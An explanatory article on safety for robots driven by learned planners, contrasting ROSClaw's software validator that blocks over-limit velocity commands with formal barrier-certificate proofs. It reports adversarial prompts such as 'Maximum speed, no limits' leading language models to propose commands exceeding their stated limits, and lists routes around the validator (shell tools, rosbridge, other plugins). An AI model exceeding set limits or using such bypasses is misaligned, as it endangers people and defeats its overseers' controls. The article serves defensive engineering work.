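# Enforced runtime invariants and formal safety certificates for robots with learned planners

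## Robots with learned planners, and what it means to keep one safe

A learned planner is a trained model that chooses what a robot should do next. It may be a language model like those behind chatbots, or a model that turns camera images and a spoken request directly into movement. Robots with learned planners accept instructions in ordinary words and attempt tasks that no programmer scripted. This flexibility makes their safety hard to assure, because nobody can list in advance every command the planner will produce.

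Engineers respond by placing more software between the planner and the robot. That software can enforce a rule, such as a speed limit, by rejecting or changing every command that would break it. A condition that software keeps true in this way is an enforced runtime invariant. A formal safety certificate is a checkable mathematical proof that a robot always satisfies a stated safety property, given a stated model of the robot and stated assumptions. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) presents a software layer that connects language models to robots, and calls the layer's guarantees "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates". The distinction depends on what a command is and how much happens between the command and the robot's motion.

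### From an instruction to the wheels

Suppose someone tells a wheeled robot to go to the charging dock at the end of the corridor. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes the cycle that follows. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a model selects an action, controllers turn that action into commands, and actuators (here the motors) carry them out. Then the sensors measure again.

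For this errand, the learned planner turns the instruction into a destination, given as a point on a map and a direction to face. It passes the destination to a navigation layer, such as the Nav2 package. According to Nav2's *Navigation Servers* documentation, a path planner computes a route to the goal using a representation of the whole area, and a controller follows the route using a representation of the robot's immediate surroundings. The path planner is separate from the learned planner and does not interpret the instruction.

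The controller outputs a velocity command, which specifies a forward speed in metres per second and a turning rate in radians per second. Another controller converts this command into wheel speeds. On a robot with one driven wheel on each side, a distance W apart, a forward speed v and a turning rate ω require the left wheel to roll at v − ωW/2 and the right wheel at v + ωW/2. Dividing each speed by the wheel's radius gives the rotation rate that the motor must hold.

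Even the last conversion, from a speed command to wheel rotation, can go wrong. The documentation for ROS 2's *diff_drive_controller*, a standard component for this job, warns that a wrong wheel radius setting makes the robot move faster or slower than expected. If the radius is set to 0.050 m, a command for 1.0 m/s makes the wheels turn at 20 radians per second. If the tyres' true radius is 0.055 m, the robot then travels at 1.1 m/s.

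The navigation layer, the wheel controller and the sensor drivers are separate programs, and on many robots they exchange messages through ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an open-source platform for developing robot applications, which runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. ROS 2 organises a robot's software into units called nodes, which communicate mostly through named channels called topics. One node publishes data on a topic, and any node that needs the data subscribes to it. Laser readings commonly travel on the /scan topic, the robot's estimate of its own position and speed on /odom, and velocity commands on /cmd_vel. For longer jobs, such as a trip through Nav2, ROS 2 provides actions, which carry a goal, send back progress reports and allow cancellation.

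A velocity command usually has the message type Twist, which ROS 2's *geometry_msgs* documentation defines as a velocity in three-dimensional space with a linear part and an angular part. Each part has three numbers, but the wheel controller uses only two of the six, forward speed and rotation about the vertical axis. The message doesn't include where the robot is, what is in front of it or how long the motion should last. The wheel controller sets a crude limit on how long a command stays in effect by stopping the robot, by default, when no new command has arrived for half a second.

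Topics are also anonymous. According to the ROS 2 *Topics* documentation, a message from any publisher reaches every subscriber, and a subscriber does not generally know which publisher sent it. A wheel controller will therefore respond in the same way to a velocity message from Nav2, the learned planner or a technician's joystick. ROS 2 supports access-control policies that restrict who may publish on a topic, but designers have to configure them.

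### Two kinds of learned planner

A language model produces text, which cannot move a robot by itself, so developers give the model tools. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing its name and parameters in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* documentation describes a planner that accepts text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page calls it "a high-level brain for robots", which leaves motor execution to a separate model.

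In ROSClaw, a tool call can send a destination to Nav2 or publish a velocity command directly. The model then reads the result and writes its next call. Cardenas and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and tasks of 6 to 15 turns took tens of seconds. A robot that keeps moving at 1.0 m/s covers 1.3 to 2.3 metres during one turn. The team concluded that this pace suits deliberate, task-level decisions, and that obstacle avoidance needs dedicated controllers with loops shorter than 100 milliseconds.

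A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motions directly instead of making a tool call. These motions can be specified as, for example, the velocity of a robot's hand or the torque at each joint. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach's breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to generate robot actions directly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest VLA in November.

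VLAs are faster than tool-calling planners but still slow for motor control. According to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), most of them run 3 to 10 times a second, while industrial robot controllers need inputs at least 500 times a second. Action chunks, which are sequences of future actions that the model predicts all at once, partly make up for this. In an example from *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts ten actions, the robot executes the first five, and a new chunk then replaces the rest. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out that executing more of each chunk makes the motion smoother but delays the robot's reaction to changes around it.

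Wen and colleagues ran VLAs in a simulator on tasks with a target moving at 0.1 m/s and added a delay of 100 milliseconds between observation and action. The success rate fell from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another, partly because the target had moved by the time the model finished computing. The tests measured how well the models handled objects, not safety. However, a person who walks into the robot's path presents the same difficulty, since every action in a chunk is based on images from before that moment.

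A robot can use both kinds of planner, with a language model breaking an errand into steps and a VLA executing them. A speed limit then has to hold whatever either planner outputs.

### Why telling the planner the limit is not enough

The easiest way to impose a speed limit is to write it into the planner's instructions. Cardenas and colleagues tried this with four language models from early 2026, each controlling the same small wheeled robot. The instructions included limits of 1.0 m/s forward and 1.5 radians per second of turning, and a rule to obey them. The researchers then gave each model ten adversarial prompts, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", ten times each.

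All four models proposed forbidden commands. GPT-5.2 did so on 9 of its 100 prompts and Llama 4 Maverick on 43, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in between. When a proposal broke a speed limit, the typical excess ranged from 22% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Llama 4 Maverick. ROSClaw's software blocked all of the forbidden commands before they reached the robot. The prompts were designed to provoke violations and the models are no longer current, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model controlling an office robot would propose an excessive speed today. But the results do show that a model can propose exceeding a limit even when it has been given that limit as a number.

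Stating the limit seemed to help. When the experimenters removed the numbers from the instructions, GPT-5.2's violation rate rose from 9% to 12%, a difference that could be due to chance, and in a second framework called ROSA it rose from 14% to 22%. Instructions that reduce violations are worth including, but enforcing a limit means preventing all of them.

An instruction cannot guarantee that a learned planner obeys a limit. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) represents a VLA as a conditional probability distribution, π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of each action a given the observations so far, o, and the instruction in words, l. Adding "stay below 1.0 m/s" to l shifts these probabilities, but nothing in the expression sets the probability of a faster action to zero. Training does not do so either. Most VLAs learn by imitation, which makes the actions of human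 demonstrators more probable, so such a model keeps to a limit only to the extent that its demonstrators did, and in situations that resemble theirs. The same argument applies to a language model that writes tool calls, because it also draws its output from a probability distribution over possible texts.

Some VLAs have a kind of hard limit built into their output stage. It encodes each action using a fixed set of numerical bins, so the model cannot output a speed beyond the last bin, whatever the instruction.

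An attacker may also supply some of the planner's inputs. Li and colleagues survey attacks that work through wording or through a printed patch in the camera's view. If a limit exists only as text in the planner's input, other parts of that input can outweigh it.

### A robot in a corridor

One example is enough to compare the different guarantees. A wheeled robot drives along a straight corridor towards its dock. Its laser range sensor measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction it scans, so it cannot detect anything behind a wall. Doors open onto the corridor, and a person may step out of one at any time.

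| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Permitted speed | 1.0 m/s |
| Braking (speed lost per second) | 1.0 m/s² |
| Time between control decisions | 0.1 s |

These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The permitted speed happens to equal the limit in the ROSClaw experiments, but the braking rate and decision interval are not those of a particular robot.

The **state** of the robot and its surroundings is the set of quantities at one instant that determine what can happen next. For example, the robot is 6 m along the corridor and moving at 0.8 m/s, its latest command is for 1.0 m/s, and a person stands 3 m ahead of it. A **run** is a sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through from some starting state, such as one trip to the dock recorded every 0.1 s. Many runs can begin from the same state, because the person may step out early, late or never.

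A **safety property** requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite moment in a run. An example is "the robot never touches the person." "The robot eventually reaches the dock" is not a safety property, because at any moment a robot that hasn't arrived might still do so. An **invariant** is a condition that is true in every state of every run. For example, "the latest commanded speed is at most 1.0 m/s" is an invariant if no state in any run has a higher commanded speed.

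A **model of the robot** is a mathematical rule for how the state changes, and has nothing to do with the trained model inside a planner. For the corridor robot, with speed v, position p and a constant acceleration a during one interval of 0.1 s, the rule is:

v′ = v + 0.1a

p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a

where v′ and p′ are the values at the end of the interval. With full braking from 1.0 m/s, a is −1.0, so after one interval the robot is moving at 0.9 m/s and has advanced 0.095 m. This rule leaves out wheel slip, sloping floors and any delay before the brakes act. It also leaves out the person, whose movement needs a rule of its own, for instance a bound on how far anyone can walk in 0.1 s.

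In a **closed loop**, a system's actions affect what it senses next, and what it senses affects its next action. The corridor robot slows because its laser measures a shorter distance ahead, and slowing changes the next measurement. A planner tested on recorded images is not in a closed loop, because its outputs can't change the next image. Collisions happen in the closed loop, which includes the planner, the controllers, the robot's body and the person in the doorway.

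Let u be the speed in the corridor robot's latest command and d the gap between the robot and the person. The speed limit requires u ≤ 1.0 m/s in every state, and avoiding a collision requires d > 0 in every state. Software that checks each command can make the first condition an invariant, but this doesn't guarantee the second, because the robot can still hit the person at 1.0 m/s or less.

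## What an invariant enforced in software guarantees

ROSClaw keeps commanded speeds within a limit by checking each command before the robot receives it. Cardenas and colleagues built it as a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs language models as agents. OpenClaw sends the model its instructions, executes the tools the model calls and returns the results. The plugin adds tools for ROS 2 and a software validator that allows or blocks each call. The validator's guarantees depend on its position between the model and the motors.

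### One command through ROSClaw

Before the model starts work, a ROS 2 node lists the topics, actions and services on the robot (a service is a request that gets a single reply). ROSClaw copies this list into the model's instructions, along with the speed limits. The model also gets eight tools. Four can change something: ros2_publish sends a message on a topic, ros2_action sends a goal such as a destination for Nav2, ros2_service calls a service, and ros2_param_set changes a setting in a running program. The other four read sensor topics, read settings, list the available topics and fetch camera images.

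Sensor data reaches every model in a standard format. Models that accept images can receive the camera frame itself. For other models, a small vision-language model first converts the frame into a text description with fixed fields, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

Suppose someone tells the corridor robot to hurry, and the model calls ros2_publish with a forward speed of 1.4 m/s on /cmd_vel. OpenClaw runs a hook, a function that executes automatically before each tool call, and the hook hands the call to the validator. In simplified notation, the validator computes:

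(decision, reason) = V(call; policy, capabilities)

The policy contains the speed limits and an allowlist of the topics, services and actions that the model may use. The decision is either ALLOW or BLOCK. Here it is BLOCK, because the proposed 1.4 m/s exceeds the limit of 1.0 m/s. ROSClaw returns the reason to the model. If the model then proposes 0.9 m/s, the validator allows the call and ROSClaw sends the message to the robot.

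An append-only audit log records every decision and its reason, along with the time, the observation, the proposed call, and the outcome if the call went ahead. An emergency stop also halts the robot without involving the model.

Models do not always use the reason they get back when a command is blocked. In ordinary tasks, 19% of failures were loops in which a model kept reissuing a blocked command unchanged, so the robot obeyed the speed limit but made no progress. These loops made up 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 31% of Llama 4 Maverick's, and ROSClaw had no automatic way to end them.

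### The three invariants

Cardenas and colleagues list three invariants that this design enforces.

The first is bounded commands, meaning that every direct movement command ROSClaw executes satisfies ‖v‖ ≤ v_max and |ω| ≤ ω_max, where v is the commanded velocity and ω the commanded turning rate. For the wheeled robot in the experiments, v_max was 1.0 m/s and ω_max was 1.5 radians per second. The limits apply to magnitude, so a command to reverse at 1.4 m/s would also be a violation.

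Interface invariance means that every model receives the same tools, observations and policy for a given robot state. This makes comparisons between models fairer, though providers still differ in how they encode tool calls. Auditability means that the log preserves every attempt, including blocked ones.

Only the bound on commands restricts how the robot moves. The team states that "collision avoidance, workspace constraints, and formal verification require additional layers".

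### The premises behind the speed limit

An operator would like to conclude that the robot never receives a velocity command above an acceptable speed. This is broader than the invariant, which covers only direct commands that go through ROSClaw. The broader conclusion needs five premises:

1. Every command from the planner passes through the validator.
2. The validator blocks every command that exceeds the limit.
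3. The limit has a suitable value.
4. No other route to the motors is open.
5. Nothing alters a command after the check.

Computer security has long dealt with similar premises. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper proof, always be invoked, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Security engineers call the second requirement complete mediation. ROSClaw's validator applies the same idea to a robot, where the learned planner takes the place of the user's program, and topics and actions take the place of files.

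The validator's hook runs before each tool call, which covers the eight ROS 2 tools. But OpenClaw can also give a model system-level tools, including shell commands, as *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents, describes. A model with a shell on a computer connected to the robot could publish a velocity using ROS 2's command-line program, and a check that reads speeds from ros2_publish calls would not catch it. To prevent this, the operator has to disable the shell tool or keep it off the robot's network.

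Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) illustrates the general difficulty with a rule against sending messages, which works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, including any deep in the system.

The speed rule consists of only two comparisons, but a validator can still fail to block a violation. Malformed tool parameters, such as speeds that were not numbers, accounted for 38% of Llama 4 Maverick's failures on ordinary tasks. In standard computer arithmetic, any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false. A validator that blocks speeds above 1.0 will therefore let NaN through, while one that allows only speeds of at most 1.0 will block it.

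The validator may also crash. The system fails open if commands still reach the robot and fails closed if they stop. A commenter in *Proposal*, an Open Robotics forum thread about testing limits close to the motors, wants every component's behaviour after such a crash to be stated and tested.

These problems are manageable because the rule is small. Anderson's example of a mechanism that is too large was an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Code that compares two numbers with two limits can be tested thoroughly, and it is even feasible to prove the code correct mathematically.

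Protecting the validator from tampering is harder because it depends on the surrounding software. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), OpenClaw plugins run inside the main program's process, and OpenClaw treats them as trusted code. ROSClaw is one of these plugins, so another faulty or malicious plugin in the same process might interfere with the validator. An operator therefore has to trust much more code than the speed rule. Running the check in a separate process or on a separate computer would reduce the amount of code the operator has to trust.

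The robot in ROSClaw's main experiments was a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot for research and teaching. Its manufacturer, ROBOTIS, lists a maximum speed of 0.26 m/s on its *Features* page. ROSClaw's limit of 1.0 m/s is almost four times that. Unless the researchers had modified the robot, the limit excluded only commands for forward speeds that the robot could not reach.

The turning limit of 1.5 radians per second did exclude some motion, because the robot can turn at up to 1.82.

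How the robot responds to a command above its maximum speed depends on lower-level software. According to an answer to the forum question *translation velocity of turtlebot3-Burger* (2018), the software on the Burger, a smaller version of the TurtleBot3, caps speed at 0.22 m/s. If the Waffle Pi does the same at 0.26 m/s, a blocked command for 1.4 m/s would have moved the robot forward at the same speed as an allowed command for 0.5 m/s. Some allowed commands were above the published maximum. When asked to "shake and bake", American slang for hurrying up, Claude Opus 4.6 commanded a forward speed of 0.5 m/s and GPT-5.2 commanded 0.3 m/s.

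A validator enforces whatever number someone has entered, but it cannot check that the number suits the robot or the building. One approach is to attach limits to the hardware. Anthropic has previewed a standard like this, in which each device has a file listing what it measures, adjusts and refuses, according to the forum post *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*.

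ROSClaw's allowlist closes many of the other routes around the invariant. According to the project's public documentation, also by Cardenas and colleagues, the publishing tool can publish to any ROS 2 topic. In the TurtleBot3 experiments, the policy allowed the model to publish only on /cmd_vel, to send destinations to Nav2 and to read sensors. It disabled service calls and changes to settings. Without these restrictions, a model could try another command topic or change a setting that affects speed.

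The allowlist applies only to the model's tool calls. In the public version of ROSClaw, the plugin sends commands to the robot through a server called rosbridge. The validator checks commands before they reach rosbridge, so any other program that can connect to rosbridge can send a velocity without being checked. A joystick program on the robot's network can also bypass the check, since topics accept messages from any publisher unless someone has configured access control. The commenter in *Proposal* reports that most real failures come from "a second door, not a weak door", meaning a route around the check rather than a flaw in it.

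By design, ROSClaw's validator does not check the velocity commands that Nav2's controller issues during navigation. The model sends Nav2 a destination without a speed, and the controller then chooses speeds within the limits in Nav2's own settings. ROSClaw restricts which actions the model may call and logs each call. If a technician has set Nav2's maximum to 1.5 m/s, the corridor robot can drive to its dock at that speed without violating ROSClaw's invariant.

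A better place for the speed limit is the last software component before the motors, where commands from Nav2, the joystick and the model all arrive. ROS 2's standard control framework, ros2_control, already provides speed limiters and command timeouts there, as the developer who started the forum thread *Stop "Ghost Commands" on Bad Wi-Fi* later acknowledged. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends runtime monitoring and enforcement to ROS 2 actions, but checking the navigation request more carefully would not fix the problem by itself, because a monitor that reads only the goal has no speed to check.

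Software can change a command after a validator has checked it. A limiter that lowers the speed does no harm, but other changes can be unsafe. *ASTELD* reports this flaw in OpenClaw's separate system for asking a user to approve actions, where the command on the screen may differ from the one that runs. Validators need to avoid the same gap, for instance by forwarding the exact message they checked. A wrong wheel radius setting leaves the command unchanged, so the invariant still holds, but the robot may move faster than the command specifies.

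A delayed command can arrive unchanged but no longer make sense. *Stop "Ghost Commands" on Bad Wi-Fi* describes robots that execute an old velocity command after a network disruption. If the corridor robot receives "forward at 0.8 m/s" two seconds late, the speed is still within the limit, but a person may now be standing in front of the robot. A check on commands also cannot detect that commands have stopped arriving. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robot agents, therefore monitors heartbeats, regular signals whose absence shows that a program has stalled or lost its connection.

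The invariant that Cardenas and colleagues state still holds despite most of these problems because it is worded narrowly. The broader conclusion holds only if the robot has a limiter near the motors, settings that match the hardware, and restricted access to its network.

### What the experiment measured

The table gives fuller results for the experiment with adversarial prompts, which the researchers ran on the TurtleBot3.

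| Model | Prompts with a blocked call (of 100) | Average blocked calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 1.21 |

That makes about 250 blocked calls, and Cardenas and colleagues report that no out-of-policy command was executed. In smaller tests, the share of prompts with a blocked call ranged from 12% to 48% on a four-legged robot and from 14% to 54% on a humanoid, and ROSClaw again blocked every out-of-policy call. The team attributes the higher rates to the larger number of actions these robots offer.

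The proposal rates are informative, but the 100% interception rate is weaker evidence than it appears because it follows largely from the scoring rule. A prompt counted as an out-of-policy attempt when the log contained at least one BLOCK decision. A forbidden command that the validator wrongly allowed would leave no BLOCK entry and so would not count as an attempt. A stronger test would use a separate program to record the messages that arrive on /cmd_vel and compare them with the limits.

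In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report that their layer of runtime checks blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions in simulation. Because the figure is below 100%, something other than the layer's own blocking decisions must have determined which actions counted as unauthorised, so the figure measures the layer's errors.

The ROSClaw metrics also don't measure collisions. They cover how often the robot completed its task, how many prompts led to a blocked call, how many calls ROSClaw blocked per prompt, and how far the proposed speeds exceeded the limits. A patrol between waypoints counted as a success if the robot's estimated position came within 0.5 m of each one and ROSClaw blocked no critical command, so a robot that bumped into a chair on the way could pass. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 m of an obstacle, but the safety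 results don't measure how well it works.

### What a fixed rule is good for

Despite these gaps, a speed rule enforced in software holds for any model, unlike instructions or training. The argument from the five premises doesn't depend on how the planner was trained or how likely it is to propose a high speed. Cardenas and colleagues could switch models by changing one setting, and the same limits applied. Even if an attacker gets the model to propose 3 m/s, the robot stays within the speed limit as long as the premises hold.

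This matters for current models too. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from this autumn, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as controllers of robot arms. The arms caused or nearly caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and setting, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

A speed rule cannot prevent many of those harms. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, which an arm can do at any speed. Zhu and colleagues argue that the text of a command is not enough to judge such cases. In their system, a second model scores the safety of each action from the camera images, and actions with low scores are blocked. This reduced harm for all six planners. However, the second model can misjudge a scene, so its checks do not establish an invariant. The two methods can work together, with the fixed rule guaranteeing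 the few limits that have been written down and the model judging other hazards.

A simple rule is also fast and predictable. Comparing a speed with a limit takes a tiny, nearly constant amount of time. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno built a more ambitious check, which uses a general-purpose logic solver to evaluate each movement command and keep a small drone inside a permitted area. They could not guarantee how long the solver would take, so they had to add a second mechanism that makes the drone hover whenever the answer is late.

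Cardenas and colleagues also used ROSClaw's log to trace failed tasks to particular causes, such as malformed parameters or repeated blocked commands. After an accident, investigators could use it to establish which command the model proposed and why ROSClaw allowed it. For a trip controlled by Nav2, the log would show the destination, but investigators would need Nav2's own records for the speeds.

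### Which properties a monitor can enforce

The speed limit was easy to enforce. Could a better validator enforce "the robot never touches the person" in the same way? Schneider worked out a general limit on what software monitors can enforce when they observe each step a program is about to take and stop the program before a forbidden one. Monitors cannot enforce any more rules if the program is allowed to substitute another step, as ROSClaw does.

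A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. A violation must be final, because the monitor cannot predict whether later steps would make up for it. Every violation must also show up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties in the sense defined earlier, which include "no command exceeds 1.0 m/s" but not "the robot eventually reaches the dock".

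A monitor's rules can also depend on earlier steps. One of Schneider's examples prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A robot's validator could similarly block forward motion after an emergency stop until someone resets the robot. When several monitors run in sequence, the system satisfies all of their rules, so engineers can add a limit on turning or on the rate of commands without redesigning the speed check.

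But a monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can't prevent the violation because it happens when time runs out, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a precise condition. They divide the events in a run into controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, and events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Before each event, the monitor checks whether the event would break the rule, given the run so far. If it would, the monitor prevents the event if it is controllable, and otherwise can only detect the violation. A rule is therefore enforceable only if every violation can be traced to a controllable action after which nothing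 can repair the run.

Two of their examples show the difference. "No login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable because the monitor can refuse the login. "Every request gets a delivery within three time units" is not enforceable, because the violation occurs at a tick of the clock and the monitor cannot make the delivery happen.

The corridor robot's validator can issue a BLOCK decision for a velocity command, which is controllable, but not for contact with a person, which is only observable. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.8 m/s when someone steps out 0.2 m ahead of it and stands still. Because no contact has occurred yet, a monitor that enforces exactly "no contact" has not intervened. Even if it now blocks every forward command and the robot brakes at 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 0.32 m to stop, so it hits the person.

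A monitor can still prevent collisions indirectly, by enforcing a stricter rule about commands. In Schneider's analysis, a monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it. For example, the validator might forbid any speed from which the robot could not stop within the distance it knows to be clear. De Niza and colleagues similarly define a command to their drone as safe only if the enforcer can still keep the drone inside its area afterward.

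The validator can guarantee that every command obeys the stricter rule. Showing that obeying the rule prevents contact requires a proof about the robot's motion, because the outcome also depends on the brakes, the sensors and how people move.

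## What a formal safety certificate is

A proof about a robot's motion applies to a mathematical description of the robot, not to the machine itself. Anyone who offers such a proof therefore has to state what the description contains and when it is accurate. A formal safety certificate has five parts:

1. A model of the robot, including how its controller chooses commands.
2. A starting condition, which specifies the states in which a run may begin.
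3. Assumptions about sensors, brakes, timing and surroundings, under which the model matches the real robot.
4. A safety property, which specifies the unsafe states that no run may enter.
5. A proof that every run of the model from an allowed starting state satisfies the property.

Researchers use the word "certificate" for different things. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, call the finished mathematical proof a correctness certificate. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, use the word for a function that assigns a number to each state and whose properties imply that the system meets its requirement. With such a function, someone can verify the system by proving a few inequalities about its states instead of checking infinitely many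 runs. The function is only a candidate until someone proves those inequalities.

### A barrier certificate for the corridor robot

Suppose the corridor ends in a wall, and the robot should stop half a metre short of it. Let d be the distance in metres from the front of the robot to the wall. Every 0.1 s, the controller measures d and commands this speed in metres per second:

v = min(1.0, d − 0.5)

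The robot drives at 1.0 m/s until it is 1.5 m from the wall and then slows down. The model is d′ = d − 0.1v, where d is the distance to the wall, v is the robot's speed, and d′ is the distance after one interval. Runs may start anywhere with d ≥ 0.5, and states with d ≤ 0 are unsafe. The assumptions are that the laser measures d exactly, that every decision arrives on time, and that the robot travels at the commanded speed throughout each interval.

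A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions, which Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, state for systems that move in steps like this one:

- B ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B < 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B ≥ 0 now, then B ≥ 0 after the next step.

For this robot, B = d − 0.5 works. Every starting state has d ≥ 0.5, so B ≥ 0. Every unsafe state has d ≤ 0, so B is −0.5 or lower. For the remaining condition, notice that the controller commands v = min(1.0, B), which is never more than B. If B ≥ 0, then after one step:

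B′ = B − 0.1v ≥ B − 0.1B = 0.9B ≥ 0

The condition B ≥ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every possible step preserves it. No run of the model reaches the wall, whatever its length or starting position, whereas testing could have covered only some of the starting positions.

The proof also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose a real robot is 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 1.0 m/s when the controller takes over. The controller commands a speed of zero, and in the model the robot stops at once. If its brakes slow it by 1.0 m/s every second, the real robot needs 0.5 m to stop, so it comes to rest touching the wall. The algebra is still correct, but the assumption of instant speed changes is false for this robot. A better model would include the robot's speed in the state, and its starting condition would exclude a fast robot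 close to the wall.

When a state changes continuously, there is no next step to check. Instead, B must be increasing wherever it equals zero. To become negative, B would first have to fall to zero, and there it is rising. (Edwards and colleagues reverse the signs, so that B is positive in unsafe states, but the argument is the same.)

Cao and colleagues work through a continuous example with two changing quantities, x₁ and x₂, and the function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². B is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, zero on the circle and negative outside. All runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region lies outside the circle. Proving that B rises at every point on the circle is the hard part, because the equations of motion include a cosine and a cube. The proof shows that B rises there at a rate of at least 0.3.

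A language model proposed both the function and the controller in this example. Solvers, which are programs that search for counterexamples, confirmed the conditions on the starting and unsafe states and confirmed that the controller stays within its permitted inputs. The solver ran out of time after 30 seconds on the condition at the circle. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and Lean accepted its third attempt.

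A proof that Lean has checked is called machine-checked. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) explains that a small core program performs the final check, so nobody has to trust the language model or other software that produced the proof. Lean does not check that the definitions describe what their author intended. If an engineer measured d from the laser in the middle of the robot instead of from its front, the proof above would still pass, but the robot would stop closer to the wall than the engineer expected.

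Cao and colleagues checked 19 certificates that existing tools had accepted, some under loosened conditions, and could confirm only 11 under the exact conditions. Failing to find a certificate does not show that a system is unsafe. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a barrier certificate exists whenever a system is safe, but it may be hard to find. The method in *LLM2Cert* verified 81 of 105 test problems and left 24 unresolved.

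### Ways to obtain a proof

A deductive proof derives the property from the model by rules of logic, as the algebra did in the wall example. Mitsch and colleagues produced such proofs for ground robots that avoid obstacles, using a logic that describes a controller's decisions and the robot's continuous motion together. Their models represent quantities such as the maximum speed as symbols, so one proof covers every value. The models also leave unknown choices open, such as how an obstacle moves below a known top speed. The main drawback is the expertise required, since someone usually has to find the right invariant before the software can check it.

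Model checking explores every state that a model can reach. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the run that led to it, which helps engineers fix the fault. The method suits software, which often has a limited number of relevant states. In *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2*, Choton, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) translate a ROS 2 program into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. They prove that the translation has exactly the same executions as their model of the program. An engineer could then check, for instance, whether a stop message always reaches its subscriber within a deadline. Model checking gets harder as systems grow, because ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations.

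Another method computes a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given time. Suppose the corridor robot is between 6.0 and 6.1 m along the corridor, moves at 0.9 to 1.0 m/s, and may brake at any rate up to 1.0 m/s². After 0.1 s, it must be between 6.085 and 6.2 m along, at a speed between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s. A computer repeats this calculation for each interval and rounds outward so that it never omits a possible state. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one during the period covered. The result doesn't cover later times unless the sets stop growing. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that planning with reachable sets can require too much computation.

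### Tests, probabilities and approvals

Tests cover only the runs that someone tried. Mitsch and colleagues point out that testing and simulation can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. *LLM2Cert* tests each candidate function on sample states but says that passing this step "provides no guarantee". Unlike proofs, however, tests can use the real robot and so expose an unrealistic model.

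A "neural certificate" may not have been proved. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) discuss controllers trained with neural networks that serve as certificate functions. These controllers may perform well in experiments, but they have no formal guarantee unless someone verifies the function.

A statistical bound is an upper limit on how often failures happen. If a robot completes 1,000 trips without a collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.3% per trip, provided the trips were independent and future trips resemble them. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use "guarantee" in this probabilistic sense and say explicitly that they do not mean a deterministic proof. They propose separate checks on a robot's plan,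 surroundings and motion. If each check succeeds with probability 0.99, all three succeed with probability at least 0.97.

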